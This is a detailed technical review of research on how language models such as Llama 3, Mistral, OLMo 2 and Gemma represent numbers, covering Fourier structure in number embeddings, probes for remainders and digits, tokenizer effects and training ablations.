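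The exception, OLMo 2 32B, shows that a 0–999 tokenizer does not guarantee sinusoidal embeddings and that a model can do arithmetic well without them. The second point applies only to the embeddings, since the model's layers could still build a regular shape from irregular input. The probe's failure also doesn't mean the information is missing because, as Kadlčík and colleagues acknowledge, their method works only where the embeddings have the structure it assumes.

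### Agreement between models and between layers

Two models can both have sinusoidal embeddings and still arrange the numbers differently. To examine this, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the embeddings of eight Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 models. The paper is a follow-up by largely the same team and appeared at ICML in 2026.

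They compared the models using representational similarity analysis. For each model, this method measures how similar every pair of number embeddings is, which gives 499,500 similarities for 1,000 numbers. It then measures how well these lists of similarities agree between models. Because the method doesn't compare coordinates directly, two models can get a high score even if their vectors have different lengths or point in different directions, as long as the same pairs of numbers are close together or far apart in both.

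For every pair of models, the representations of numbers matched better than those of a random sample of 1,000 word pieces that all the models share. Some models, especially in the Phi family, aligned less well with the rest. Random word pieces are a fairly easy baseline to beat, because numbers, unlike word pieces, have an obvious order. The score also doesn't show what shape the representations share, since models that only grouped numbers by size would also score well.

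To compare the shapes of the models' number embeddings more directly, Štefánik and colleagues reduced each model's embeddings to their main directions, applied a Fourier transform and ranked the frequencies by strength. The same 63 frequencies were strongest in every model. A transform of 1,000 numbers has about 500 distinct frequencies, so two random selections of 63 would share only about eight.

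Štefánik and colleagues chose 63 because it is the length of the longest list of frequencies on which all the models agree perfectly. Agreement here means that every model's list contains the same frequencies, regardless of their order or strength. Much of the list could come from decimal notation, because any pattern that depends only on a number's last two digits has all its power at 50 of the 500 frequencies. Models that had each learned the last two digits, in any form, could therefore agree on most of the list.

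Štefánik and colleagues next examined how numbers are represented across the layers of six models. They designed a stricter probe, in which each feature is a single sine wave with a learned frequency, height and starting point. The numbers came from recipes, medical codes, dated documents and maths problems. The probe identified unseen numbers with more than 80 percent accuracy at nearly all layers, and most of the exceptions were at the first and last layers.

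Štefánik and colleagues found that a probe fitted at one layer of Llama 3.2 1B also worked well at most other layers, except the first and last. In all six models, a probe fitted to all layers but one was close to 100 percent accurate on the remaining layer when that layer was in the middle of the model. The researchers traced most of this consistency to the way each layer adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, but they note that this addition doesn't force a model to preserve the waves.

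They also found that in Llama 3.2 1B, probes fitted on ordinary text worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes fitted on arithmetic prompts did not work well on ordinary text. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix on arithmetic problems, so it may not extend to ordinary text.

In a final experiment, Štefánik and colleagues took problems that a model had got wrong and pushed its hidden states towards the pattern for the correct answer. With the best settings, this corrected up to 30 percent of the errors in multiplication and up to 42 percent in division. Later layers can evidently use the pattern. But because the researchers supplied the correct answer, the experiment doesn't show that an imprecise pattern caused the errors.

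### How far the universality extends

The paper's abstract describes the number representations as "almost perfectly universal". Because of hardware limits, the study left out models with more than 30 billion parameters, including OLMo 2 32B, the one known exception. More importantly, every model in both studies splits numbers the same way. Kadlčík and colleagues selected their models for this property, and the probes of Štefánik and colleagues use the numbers from 0 to 999 as the possible answers for every model.

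The models also share much of their vocabulary. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Data Mixture Inference* that Llama 3's tokenizer copies its first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's and adds 27,744 more, mainly for languages other than English. Walsh and colleagues took OLMo 2's vocabulary and splitting rule from GPT-3.5's tokenizer too. Phi 4 also uses an OpenAI tokenizer, with a vocabulary of about 100,000 entries. The smaller Phi-4-Mini uses a later one with 200,064 entries, according to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025). GPT-4o's vocabulary is the same size. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how tokenizers affect models, reports that GPT-4o's tokenizer also groups digits in threes.

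Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 learn similar number embeddings even though different companies built them with different training data and model designs. But all three tokenize numbers the same way, so their agreement can't show whether the tokenizer affects the embeddings.

Part of that question would be easy to test, because GPT-2 and Llama 3 both have a token for every number from 0 to 520. Representational similarity analysis on those 521 numbers would show whether the two vocabularies lead to the same arrangement, although the models also differ in size, age and training data.

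### Remainders in eight pretrained models

Fu and colleagues compared models with different vocabularies by training linear classifiers to predict remainders, rather than exact values, from number embeddings. They tested eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 have all 1,000 number tokens, Falcon-Mamba-7B lacks only one, and GPT-2 and Mamba-2.8B lack some of these tokens. The two Mamba models also differ from the others in processing text without attention.

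The table gives Cohen's kappa in percent for seven of the periods that Fu and colleagues tested.

| Model | Number tokens | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 819 | 99.4 | −3.5 | 64.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 | 99.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 819 | 99.8 | −10.4 | 77.6 | 98.4 | −12.8 | −8.7 | 99.4 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 877 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 96.8 | 99.9 | 5.7 | 30.6 | 99.9 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 999 | 100.0 | 48.5 | 84.0 | 100.0 | −8.1 | 3.3 | 100.0 |
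| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,000 | 100.0 | 34.3 | 95.7 | 99.7 | −7.1 | −2.9 | 99.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,000 | 100.0 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 99.9 | −10.1 | −1.1 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,000 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 82.0 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,000 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

The vocabulary makes almost no difference for periods 2, 5 and 10, where the lowest score is 98.4, for GPT-2 XL at period 5. A number's remainder when divided by 2, 5 or 10 depends only on its last digit, so all eight models have learned the last digit of nearly every number that has its own token.

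For period 3, however, the three Llama models score 34.3, 73.7 and 99.8 even though they have the same number tokens, so the tokenizer can't explain the difference. Mamba-2.8B scores 99.4 although its vocabulary lacks tokens for 123 of the numbers. Having a token for every number is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to learn the remainder modulo 3.

A high score at period 3 is also evidence that the embedding doesn't just store the hundreds, tens and units digits separately, because the remainder on division by 3 depends on the sum of all the digits. If the digits were stored separately, a linear classifier would score each possible remainder by adding up one contribution per digit. For any fixed hundreds digit, three consecutive tens digits and three consecutive units digits form nine numbers. Over these nine numbers, the scores for the correct remainder add up to the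 same total as the scores for the next remainder, because every contribution enters both totals equally often. The correct remainder therefore can't have the highest score for all nine numbers.

Every hundred numbers contain nine such groups that don't overlap, so the classifier would get at least nine of the hundred wrong, and its kappa could not exceed 86.5 percent. Llama-3-8B, Mamba-2.8B and DeepSeek-V3 all score well above that, so their embeddings must contain something that combines the digits, such as a circle of period 3. Neither separate digit circles nor the helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 includes a circle of that period.

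Fu and colleagues suggest that such remainders become readable in larger or newer models. This fits the three Llama models and DeepSeek-V3, which is by far the largest model in the table and the only one to do well at periods 7 and 9. Their suggestion doesn't explain why Mamba-2.8B beats the larger Falcon-Mamba-7B at period 3. The tokenizer can't be the cause of a difference between two Llama models, but the cause can't be identified from the table because the eight models differ in training data and design as well as size.

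The negative scores are also too far below zero to be accidents. At period 7, Llama-3-8B's kappa of −10.2 corresponds to an accuracy of about 5.5 percent, compared with 14.3 percent for guessing. This is probably because the embedding of an unseen number resembles those of the numbers 1 or 10 away from it. Those numbers never have the same remainder as the unseen number when divided by 7, so a classifier that relies on the resemblance will be wrong more often than one that guesses.

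The table includes no model with a single-digit tokenizer, because the classifiers read the embeddings of single-token numbers and such a model has only ten, too few for a meaningful test. "Every vocabulary tested" means every vocabulary in which at least 819 of the first 1,000 numbers are single tokens. The results show that models can learn the periods 2, 5 and 10 when some numbers lack their own token, but not whether they would learn them without any multi-digit tokens. Qwen 3 would make a useful comparison, since *TokSuite* reports that its tokenizer follows GPT-4's rules for splitting text except that it separates every digit. But the comparison would have to use hidden states at the last digit.

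## Models trained on altered text: what number-token counts explain

The eight pretrained models differ in many ways, so Fu and colleagues trained small models and changed one factor at a time. They also ran a test without a model. They measured how often each of the 1,000 number tokens appears in text, treated these values as a single coordinate, and applied the Fourier transform. The resulting spectrum has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, as the spectra of number embeddings do.

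### Why counts have spikes

People favour round numbers. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus and found round numbers more often than other numbers of similar size. One reason is that a speaker can use a round number for nearby values, such as 100 for an audience of 103, but can't use 103 for an audience of 100.

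Extra weight on multiples of ten is enough to produce all three spikes, at periods 10, 5 and 2. As in the example of a vocabulary with gaps, the extra weight adds up at these periods, while the weight that all numbers share cancels out.

Real preferences for particular numbers are more varied. In *The compositional nature of number concepts*, Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025) studied how often the numbers from 1 to 99 occur in books. After controlling for each number's size, they found that divisibility by 10 raised log frequency most (a coefficient of 1.13), followed by divisibility by 5 (0.40), 3 (0.13) and 2 (0.12). Divisibility by 7 had no significant effect.

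Multiples of three therefore get about the same boost as even numbers, but period 3 is not among the spikes. This is probably because a boost for multiples of $d$ affects only one number in $d$, so it contributes its coefficient divided by $d$. Period 2 gets $0.12/2$ from the even numbers and another $1.13/10$ from the multiples of ten, 0.173 in total. Period 3 gets only $0.13/3$, or 0.043. Power grows with the square of these totals, so period 2 has about 16 times the power of period 3. This is a rough estimate, because it applies figures for numbers below 100 in books to a different range and a different kind of text.

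Counts also need a way into the embeddings. All the small models that Fu and colleagues trained use weight tying, which means that one table serves both for reading tokens and for predicting them. To predict the next token, such a model takes the dot product of its final hidden state $h$ with every embedding $e(n)$ and converts the results into probabilities. If 350 differs from 347 only in being more common, the best prediction requires

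$$h \cdot e(n) = \log p_n + \text{constant},$$

where $p_n$ is the frequency of the number token $n$. Along the direction of $h$, the embeddings then follow the log frequencies and inherit their periods.

Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found evidence that prediction does shape tied tables in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*. They compared two versions of OLMo-1B, one with a tied table and one with separate tables for input and output. After a linear alignment, the tied table had a mean cosine similarity of 0.72 with the separate output table and 0.53 with the separate input table. Early in training, vector lengths in the tied and output tables varied with token frequency, while those in the input table had hardly changed from their starting values. Counts alone might therefore produce weaker spikes in a model with a separate input table.

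### The theorem on spikes and separability

If a list of counts has the same spikes as a language model, the spikes can't be good evidence that the model has sorted numbers by their last digit. Fu and colleagues turned this into a theorem. It uses two measures of spread, which apply when $T$ divides $N$. The numbers with remainder $r$ on division by $T$ form a class, and $g(r)$ is the difference between the mean embedding of that class and the mean of all $N$ embeddings. The between-class scatter measures how far apart the class means are:

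$$S_B = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1} g(r)\,g(r)^\top.$$

The within-class scatter measures how far the embeddings are from the mean of their own class. If $d(n)$ is the difference between the embedding of $n$ and the mean of its class, then

$$S_W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} d(n)\,d(n)^\top.$$

Both are matrices, because the spread can differ between directions. The trace of each matrix, written $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the total spread over all directions. Remainders are easy to read when the class means are far apart and each class is tightly packed.

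The Fourier transform contains part of this information. Let $\Phi_T$ be the total power at the frequencies $1/T, 2/T, \dots, (T-1)/T$. At these frequencies, the exponential factor in the transform is the same for all numbers with the same remainder, so the sum over all numbers reduces to a sum over the class means. This gives

$$\mathrm{Tr}(S_B) = \frac{\Phi_T}{N}.$$

The theorem has two parts:

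1. If $\Phi_T = 0$, no linear classifier can predict $n \bmod T$ better than chance.
2. For any $T \geq 2$, however much power one asks for, there are embeddings with more power than that in $\Phi_T$ on which every linear classifier stays as close to chance as one likes.

The first part is slightly too strong. Suppose the numbers from 0 to 5 have the one-coordinate embeddings −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2. The even numbers and the odd numbers both have a mean of zero, so $\Phi_2 = 0$, but the rule "negative means even" is right four times out of six. The claim does hold for a classifier fitted by logistic regression, the usual method. When all the class means are equal, the best weights are zero, so the classifier can only guess.

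For the second part, Fu and colleagues constructed an embedding with a single coordinate:

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\left\lfloor \frac{n}{T} \right\rfloor.$$

With $T = 10$, the first term depends on the last digit and the second term depends on the digits before it. Increasing $B$ moves numbers with the same last digit further apart without changing the distances between the class means. The table compares a small and a large $B$ for $A = 5$ and $N = 1000$.

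| | $B = 0.03$ | $B = 31$ |
|---|---|---|
| Position of 347 | 36.02 | 1,089 |
| Position of 357 | 36.05 | 1,120 |
| Position of 348 | 41.02 | 1,094 |
| Between-class scatter | 206.25 | 206.25 |
| Within-class scatter | 0.75 | about 801,000 |
| $\Phi_{10}$ | 206,250 | 206,250 |
| Best accuracy of a linear classifier | 100% | about 11% |

With the small $B$, 347 is next to 357, and the ten last digits form ten separate bands along the line. With the large $B$, 347 is closer to 348 than to any number that ends in 7. A linear classifier can cut the line into at most ten stretches, one for each digit, and any long stretch contains all ten last digits in about equal numbers. The classifier therefore gets about a tenth of the last digits right, although the power at period 10 is the same as with the small $B$.

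The theorem concerns the amount of power at period 10, not whether it exceeds the power at neighbouring frequencies. The proof needs a $B$ greater than 45, and at $B = 50$ the formula is $e(n) = 5n$, an ordinary number line whose spectrum slopes smoothly from long periods to short ones, with no spike at period 10. The example with $B = 31$ is more informative because the power at period 10 is still about 2.6 times that of the neighbouring frequencies.

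### Taking information out of the text

The theorem allows spikes without separability, but it doesn't determine which of the two a model will learn from ordinary text. To find out, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Each model made one pass through a sample of roughly 10 billion tokens (9.4 billion, according to the Hugging Face model card for *convergent llama 300M muon isolate*), split with Llama 3's tokenizer.

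They then took away different kinds of information about numbers:

- **Redrawing.** They replaced every number token with a random draw from the overall frequencies. If 10 made up 2 percent of all number tokens before, it still does, but it can now turn up anywhere.
- **Swapping.** They left the words in place and filled the number positions with a run of number tokens from other documents, in their original order. Numbers keep their usual neighbours among numbers but lose their connection to the words.
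- **Attention segments.** They left the text alone but divided it into segments with at most $k$ number tokens each, and the model could not attend across a boundary. With $k = 1$, no number token can influence another.
- **Short contexts.** They cut the text into windows of 2, 4, 8 or 64 tokens, which the model processed separately, instead of the usual 1,024.

| Training condition | Kappa at period 10 (%) |
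|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | 53.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| 1 number per segment | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Numbers redrawn from overall frequencies | chance |

The Fourier spectra of all these models are nearly identical. Redrawing destroys every connection between a number and its surroundings, but the spectra still have their spikes, so token frequencies are enough to produce the spikes, though not enough to produce separability.

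Frequencies are a poor guide to the last digit. If a classifier could use them to recognise every multiple of ten but learn nothing else, it would have to guess among the other nine digits for the remaining numbers, which gives an accuracy of 20 percent and a kappa of 11 percent. In real text, even multiples of ten are hard to recognise by frequency, because frequency also falls steeply with size, so a large multiple of ten can be rarer than a small number that isn't round.

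Separability requires co-occurrence information, meaning which tokens appear together, and some of this information comes from words. In the model with one number per segment, other numbers can't contribute, yet kappa still reaches 45.0 percent at period 10 and 85.9 percent at period 2. English has some direct clues to the last digit, such as the endings of 21st, 22nd and 23rd. The experiments don't identify which clues the models used, but kappa already reaches 40.6 percent with a context of two tokens, where a model can learn only which token tends to follow which.

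Other numbers in the text also contribute to kappa. After swapping, the words around a number no longer help predict it, so the remaining 28.8 percent must come from the order of the numbers themselves, as in lists and ranges. Allowing more numbers per segment also raises kappa, from 45.0 percent with one to 77.2 percent with eight, but part of that rise may come from words, because segments with more numbers are also longer. Shortening the context has a similar problem, since a shorter window contains fewer numbers as well as fewer words. The table therefore shows that words and other numbers both matter, but not how much each contributes.

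Small differences in the table may also be due to chance. The Hugging Face model *convergent-llama-300M-muon-window-64* belongs to a collection of ten models, and there are ten conditions, so each condition was probably trained only once. The gap between 85.4 and 28.8 percent is too large for this to be a concern, but the gap between 47.4 and 51.7 percent might not appear in a second run.

Even on the original text, the small model scores well below Llama 3. Its kappa is 96.1 percent at period 2, 63.5 at period 5 and 34.9 at period 4, and it stays near chance at periods 3, 7 and 9. A number's last digit determines its remainder on division by 5, but a linear classifier for period 5 needs a separate component of period 5, which this model seems to have learned less well. A circle of period 10 is not enough, because it places 2 and 7 directly opposite each other and the classifier has to give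 them the same answer.

When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned both models on sums with six-digit and nine-digit numbers, the model trained on the original text also learned addition faster than the one trained on redrawn numbers. This fits the idea that separable remainders are useful, but other differences between the models could also explain it. The second model's training text had no numbers that made sense in context, so it also lacked everything else a model can learn about numbers from text.

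### The same text with other models

Fu and colleagues also kept the text fixed and changed the model. Two of the alternatives, word2vec and PPMI (positive pointwise mutual information), are much simpler than a language model. Word2vec learns one vector per token by predicting which tokens occur near each other. PPMI starts from a table of how much more often two tokens occur together than expected from their separate frequencies. On the same 10 billion tokens, both produced clear spikes but only moderate separability. Kappa at period 10 was 29.3 percent for word2vec and 27.1 percent for PPMI.

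Word2vec and PPMI both had the unaltered text, but did worse than the transformer that saw only two tokens at a time and so could learn only from counts of adjacent pairs. Pair counts evidently contain more information about the last digit than word2vec and PPMI extract from them. This is relevant to any prediction based on corpus counts, such as the theory in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), which derives geometry from co-occurrence.

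The other alternatives are recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recent designs, while the LSTM (long short-term memory) dates from 1997. Fu and colleagues trained the recent designs and the transformer with two optimizers (procedures for adjusting a model's weights), the standard AdamW and the newer Muon.

| Model | Kappa at period 10 with Muon (%) | With AdamW (%) |
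|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not trained | near chance |

Muon helps two of the three models and slightly hurts the third, Mamba-2. Its effect on the embeddings must be indirect, because even in the Muon runs AdamW updates the embedding table and Muon updates only the weight matrices in the layers. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon produces weight matrices whose strength is spread more evenly over different directions. This might help the two models by preserving weaker signals about numbers, but it wouldn't explain why Mamba-2 does better with AdamW.

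The LSTM is the clearest real example of what the theorem allows. Its embeddings have more spectral power at period 10 than the transformer's, but a linear classifier can barely recover any remainder from them. Their spectrum closely resembles that of the raw token frequencies, which suggests that the embeddings contain little information beyond those frequencies. An LSTM with 4 layers instead of 12 gave the same result.

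To see what the spectrum misses, consider the single direction along which the classes are best separated, relative to the spread within them. The ratio of the two scatters along that direction is $\lambda_{\max}(S_W^{-1}S_B)$, and Fu and colleagues prove that it is at most

$$U = \frac{\Phi_T}{N\,\lambda_{\min}(S_W)}$$

and at least $U$ divided by $(T-1)\,\mathrm{cond}(S_W)$. Here $\lambda_{\min}(S_W)$ is the within-class spread in the direction where it is smallest, and $\mathrm{cond}(S_W)$ is the largest such spread divided by the smallest. The spectrum adds up power over all coordinates, so it can't show whether the periodic signal lies in a quiet direction or a noisy one. For the LSTM, $\mathrm{cond}(S_W)$ is 8,569. At $T = 10$ the two bounds are therefore a factor of about 77,000 apart, which leaves ample room for a large spike and a useless classifier. The LSTM's actual ratio is about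 a hundred times smaller than the transformer's.

Fu and colleagues fixed much of this by adding residual connections to the LSTM, so that each layer adds its output to its input, as in a transformer. The condition number fell to 1,048, and kappa rose to 85 percent at period 2 and 39 percent at period 10. The original LSTM had seen the same text, so separable remainders require both text that contains the co-occurrence information and a model that can use it.

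### One tokenizer in every run

All of these language models use Llama 3's tokenizer. Fu and colleagues name the tokenizer as one factor that determines whether remainders become separable, but their evidence comes from models trained only on addition. Their experiments with ordinary text vary the data, the architecture and the optimizer, so they can't show what the results would have been on the same web pages with a GPT-2-style vocabulary or a single-digit tokenizer.

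The tokenizer also affects what the alterations do, because they act on number tokens rather than complete numbers. Llama 3's tokenizer splits the year 1985 into 198 and 5. Swapping can put these two tokens into different sentences, and limiting each segment to one number token prevents the model from ever connecting them. The argument also starts from token frequencies, which would differ under another tokenizer.

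*TokSuite* provides fourteen models with the same architecture and training recipe but different tokenizers, including those of GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. About 40 percent of their training tokens are English text from FineWeb-Edu. A researcher could directly compare the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 520 in the GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 versions, without the differences in size and age that separate the original models. The comparison would not be perfect. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so a model whose tokenizer packs more text into each token learned from more text.

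## Mistral, Gemma and early Llama models: one token per digit

A model with a single-digit tokenizer receives 347 as three tokens and looks up an embedding for each. The digit 3 has the same embedding in 3, 35 and 347, so the embedding can't indicate that the 3 in 347 means three hundred. The model has to compute that from the order of the digits.

When a model processes 347 one digit at a time, attention carries the 3 and the 4 forward, so the hidden state at the 7 is the first that can represent the whole number. Each new digit changes the place value of the earlier ones. The 4 is the units digit of 34 but the tens digit of 347, and at the 7 the input so far does not show whether another digit will follow.

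A language model has to learn its own way of combining digits, and Sivakumar and Moosavi (2024) point out in *How to Leverage Digit Embeddings to Represent Numbers?* that training gives it no direct feedback on how well it does this. They combined the digit embeddings of FLAN large, a Google model, by hand. A plain sum gives 58 and 85 the same vector. A weighted sum that favours the leading digits, with weights of 2.4, 0.6 and 0.1 for the digits of 347, works much better. On average, about seven of the ten vectors nearest to a number's vector then belong to its nearest neighbours in value.

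The simplest way to combine digit tokens favours digit circles over a helix. Attention adds up vectors from different positions. If its weights don't depend on the digits' values, the result for 347 is a sum of three separate contributions, one from each digit. Such a sum can give each place its own circle, but it can't produce a circle of period 100. On that circle, the steps from 40 to 49 and from 90 to 99 point in opposite directions, but in the sum they would be identical, because the units digit changes in the same way in both. The closest the sum can get is to put all the numbers from 40 to 49 at one point, which makes a tens-digit circle. A period-100 circle needs a further computation that combines the tens and units digits, perhaps in the MLP layers that follow attention.

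### The same probe on Llama 3 and Mistral

Levy and Geva (NAACL 2025) made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of tokenizer. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers up to 2,000 one at a time and fitted circular probes to the hidden state at the last token. To test whether base 10 is special, they repeated the fit in fourteen other bases. In base 5, for example, 347 is 2342, so the probe has to recover the digits 2, 3, 4 and 2. A number counts as correct only if the probe gets every digit right.

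In base 10, the average accuracy from layer 3 onwards was 0.91 for Llama 3 and 0.92 for Mistral. In most other bases it did not exceed 0.2. Small bases are at a disadvantage because they need more digits, up to eleven in base 2 for numbers up to 2,000. But bases 13 and 14 need at most three digits, one fewer than base 10, and their accuracy was still much lower than base 10's. Base 5 did better than most, probably because a number's last decimal digit determines its last base-5 digit, and its last two decimal digits determine its last two base-5 digits.

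Levy and Geva also tried base 2,000, which treats the whole number as a single digit on one large circle. This succeeded for less than 1 percent of the numbers. The test is very strict because neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart. The result rules out a circle precise enough to identify the number, but not a rougher one that tracks the number's size.

The two models' accuracies in base 10 are nearly equal, but Mistral's probe has an easier task because the tokenizer has already separated the digits. If attention copies a 4 to the last position and keeps it apart from the other digits, the probe can place it at 144 degrees whatever shape the ten digit embeddings form. At Mistral's best layer, the probe recovered all 200 test numbers. This shows that the last token's hidden state contains every digit of the number, but not that the digits form circles.

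Llama 3 has to learn from text that 347 contains a 4, so a probe that finds the 4 in an unseen number reveals something about what the model learned. Levy and Geva also found signs of digit knowledge in the model's mistakes. When they asked Llama 3 to add seven numbers whose sum was below 1,000, most of the wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers to add, about 80 percent of the errors affected a single digit of the answer. Llama 3 writes such an answer as one token, so it can't have made these errors by choosing one wrong digit token. The same pattern would be much less surprising in Mistral, which writes each digit as a separate token.

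Levy and Geva also asked Llama 3 which of two numbers was larger when they differed in only one digit. The model was right for 94 percent of the pairs that differed in the units, 97 percent for the tens and 92 percent for the hundreds. If it compared numbers by their approximate size, it should be much less accurate on 121 and 122 than on 121 and 921. Without further training, the probes also recovered the values of up to 68.6 percent of the number words from "zero" to "fifty".

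Half of the numbers are longer than three digits, which makes the comparison between the tokenizers less clear. Llama 3 splits 1234 into 123 and 4, so at the last token it also needs attention to bring in the earlier digits. For these numbers, the probe tests much the same ability in both models. Separate accuracies for numbers below and above 1,000 would show how well Llama 3 does when a number doesn't fit in one token.

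The best evidence for a circular shape comes from plots of the hidden states along their two directions of greatest variation, but Levy and Geva show these only for Llama 3. At layer 2, the numbers from 0 to 99 form one half circle and the larger numbers form another, with values rising clockwise in both. The smallest and largest numbers in each half circle are at opposite ends, whereas a digit circle would place 9 next to 0. At layer 5, Levy and Geva averaged the hidden states of all the numbers that share a tens digit, and the ten averages did form a circular pattern. However, a period-100 circle would look almost the same, because averaging removes the difference between 40 and 49.

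### Flipping a digit in Llama 3

Levy and Geva then tested whether the model uses the digit circles. They gave Llama 3 8B questions such as "375 + 0 =" and changed the hidden state at the number's token in layer 3. Reversing the state along both directions of a digit's probe rotates that digit 180 degrees around its circle, which should change it by 5. Doing this to the tens digit of 375 should therefore make the model answer 325. They tried this with every number from 0 to 999 and each of the three digits.

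An answer counted as close if the changed digit was off by about one. The last column below shows how often a random number from 0 to 999 would be that close to the target.

| Flipped digit | Exactly as intended | Close | Close by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% | about 19% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% | about 2% |
| Units | 15% | 50% | about 0.3% |

The exact success rates are modest, but a random answer would be right only 0.1 percent of the time, and a similar edit along a straight line representing the number's value succeeded in less than 1 percent of cases. The digit directions therefore influence the answer. The results for the tens and units digits are more convincing than those for the hundreds digit, because a random answer has a fair chance of being close when the hundreds digit changes.

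To get these results, Levy and Geva had to magnify the reversed components by a factor of 19, the largest at which the model still answered with a number. They suggest that the model may have other representations of the number, or that some information leaves the number's position before layer 3. The model can also add zero by copying the token it has read, and the edit leaves most of the information about that token in place.

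They did not run this experiment on Mistral, where it would need a different design. If they flipped the tens circle at the 5 of 375, the model could still attend to the original 7 at its own position when writing the answer, so an unchanged answer would not show that the circle is unused. A fair test would have to prevent later tokens from attending to the 3 and the 7, so that the model could get the full number only from the position of its last digit.

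### Distortions at 10 and 100

The hidden states of single-digit models also contain information about a number's size. In a March 2026 study, Cacioli examined whether there is an extra gap between 9 and 10, and between 99 and 100, where numbers gain a digit. In most single-digit models, numbers also gain a token there, so the tokenizer is an obvious possible cause of any extra gap.

Cacioli placed the numbers from 4 to 20 in ordinary sentences and measured the distance between the hidden states for every pair. He compared these distances with two predictions. One used only the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers, and the other added a fixed amount to that difference whenever one number was below 10 and the other was 10 or above. He repeated the test for numbers from 70 to 130, with the boundary at 100. The table shows how much the added amount improves the rank correlation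 with the measured distances, averaged over the middle layers.

| Model | Tokens for 9 | Tokens for 10 | Gain at 10 | Gain at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1 | 1 | 0.023 | 0.319 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 1 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.305 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.162 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 3 | 0.060 | 0.268 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1 | 2 | 0.063 | 0.279 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 2 | 3 | 0.087 | 0.476 |

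(Mistral and Phi use an extra token for the space before a number.)

All six models have the gap at 10, so it doesn't require a change in the number of tokens. The step from 9 to 10 is between 1.4 and 2.3 times as long as an ordinary step in these models, while steps around 15 are not lengthened in this way. The two Llama models have the smallest increases at 10, which led Cacioli to conclude that an extra token strengthens the distortion but isn't necessary for it. This is plausible but uncertain, because the two Llama models share their pretraining and so are hardly independent examples, and Qwen's increase is almost the same as the base Llama's.

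The pattern disappears at 100, where both Llama models have larger gains than Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. Cacioli suggests that the effect is larger at 100 partly because the number of tokens changes in every tokenizer, but 99 and 100 are both single tokens in Llama 3, so this can't explain the Llama gains. The models probably learn much of the distinction from text, as GPT-J must have done with its break at 100.

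The control at 15 covers only the numbers from 11 to 19, so it cannot separate the effect of a new digit count from that of a new decade, both of which begin at 10. The control at 150 is better because 150 begins a new decade without adding a digit. The gain there is at most 0.042, so a new decade alone has little effect.

### One digit of the answer at a time

The difference between the tokenizers is larger when a model writes a number. For 347 + 231, Llama 3 writes 578 as one token, so it needs all three digits at the equals sign. Gemma 2 writes 5, 7 and 8 as separate tokens, so it needs only the 5 at the equals sign.

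Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, argue that this makes the sum a different task for the two models. Llama 3 has to choose among 1,000 possible answers at once, and its training treats 579 as wrong, with no credit for the correct 5 and 7. Gemma 2 makes three choices among ten digits and gets feedback on each. In small models that they trained from scratch, behavior also depended more on how numbers were split in the output than in the input. Of 120 papers on numerical reasoning that they surveyed, only about 10 percent reported how the models split numbers, while 69 percent compared models with different schemes without mentioning the difference.

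*The Lookahead Limitation*, an earlier study by the same researchers (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025), tested how much of a sum's answer pretrained models already represent at the equals sign. The problems added two three-digit numbers, with answers from 200 to 999. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each digit of the answer at every layer, using 4,500 problems, and tested it on another 500. The models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and the first Gemma 7B, which also has one token per digit.

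In Llama 3, the probes recovered all three digits of the answer. In Mistral and Gemma, they recovered the hundreds digit accurately and the tens digit less well, while accuracy on the units digit stayed below 0.24 at every layer, compared with 0.1 for guessing. At the equals sign, Mistral has little information about the last digit of the number it is about to write, although Levy and Geva found that it retains every digit of a number it has just read.

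The tokenizer therefore affects where researchers should look for the geometric representation of an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for a helix representing the sum at the last token before the answer, which makes sense when the whole sum is the next token. In a model with single-digit tokens, there is no reason to expect a complete representation of a sum such as 578 at that point, because the model can compute the 8 after it has written the 5 and the 7. A complete representation may form at the 8, but by then the whole number is already in the model's input.

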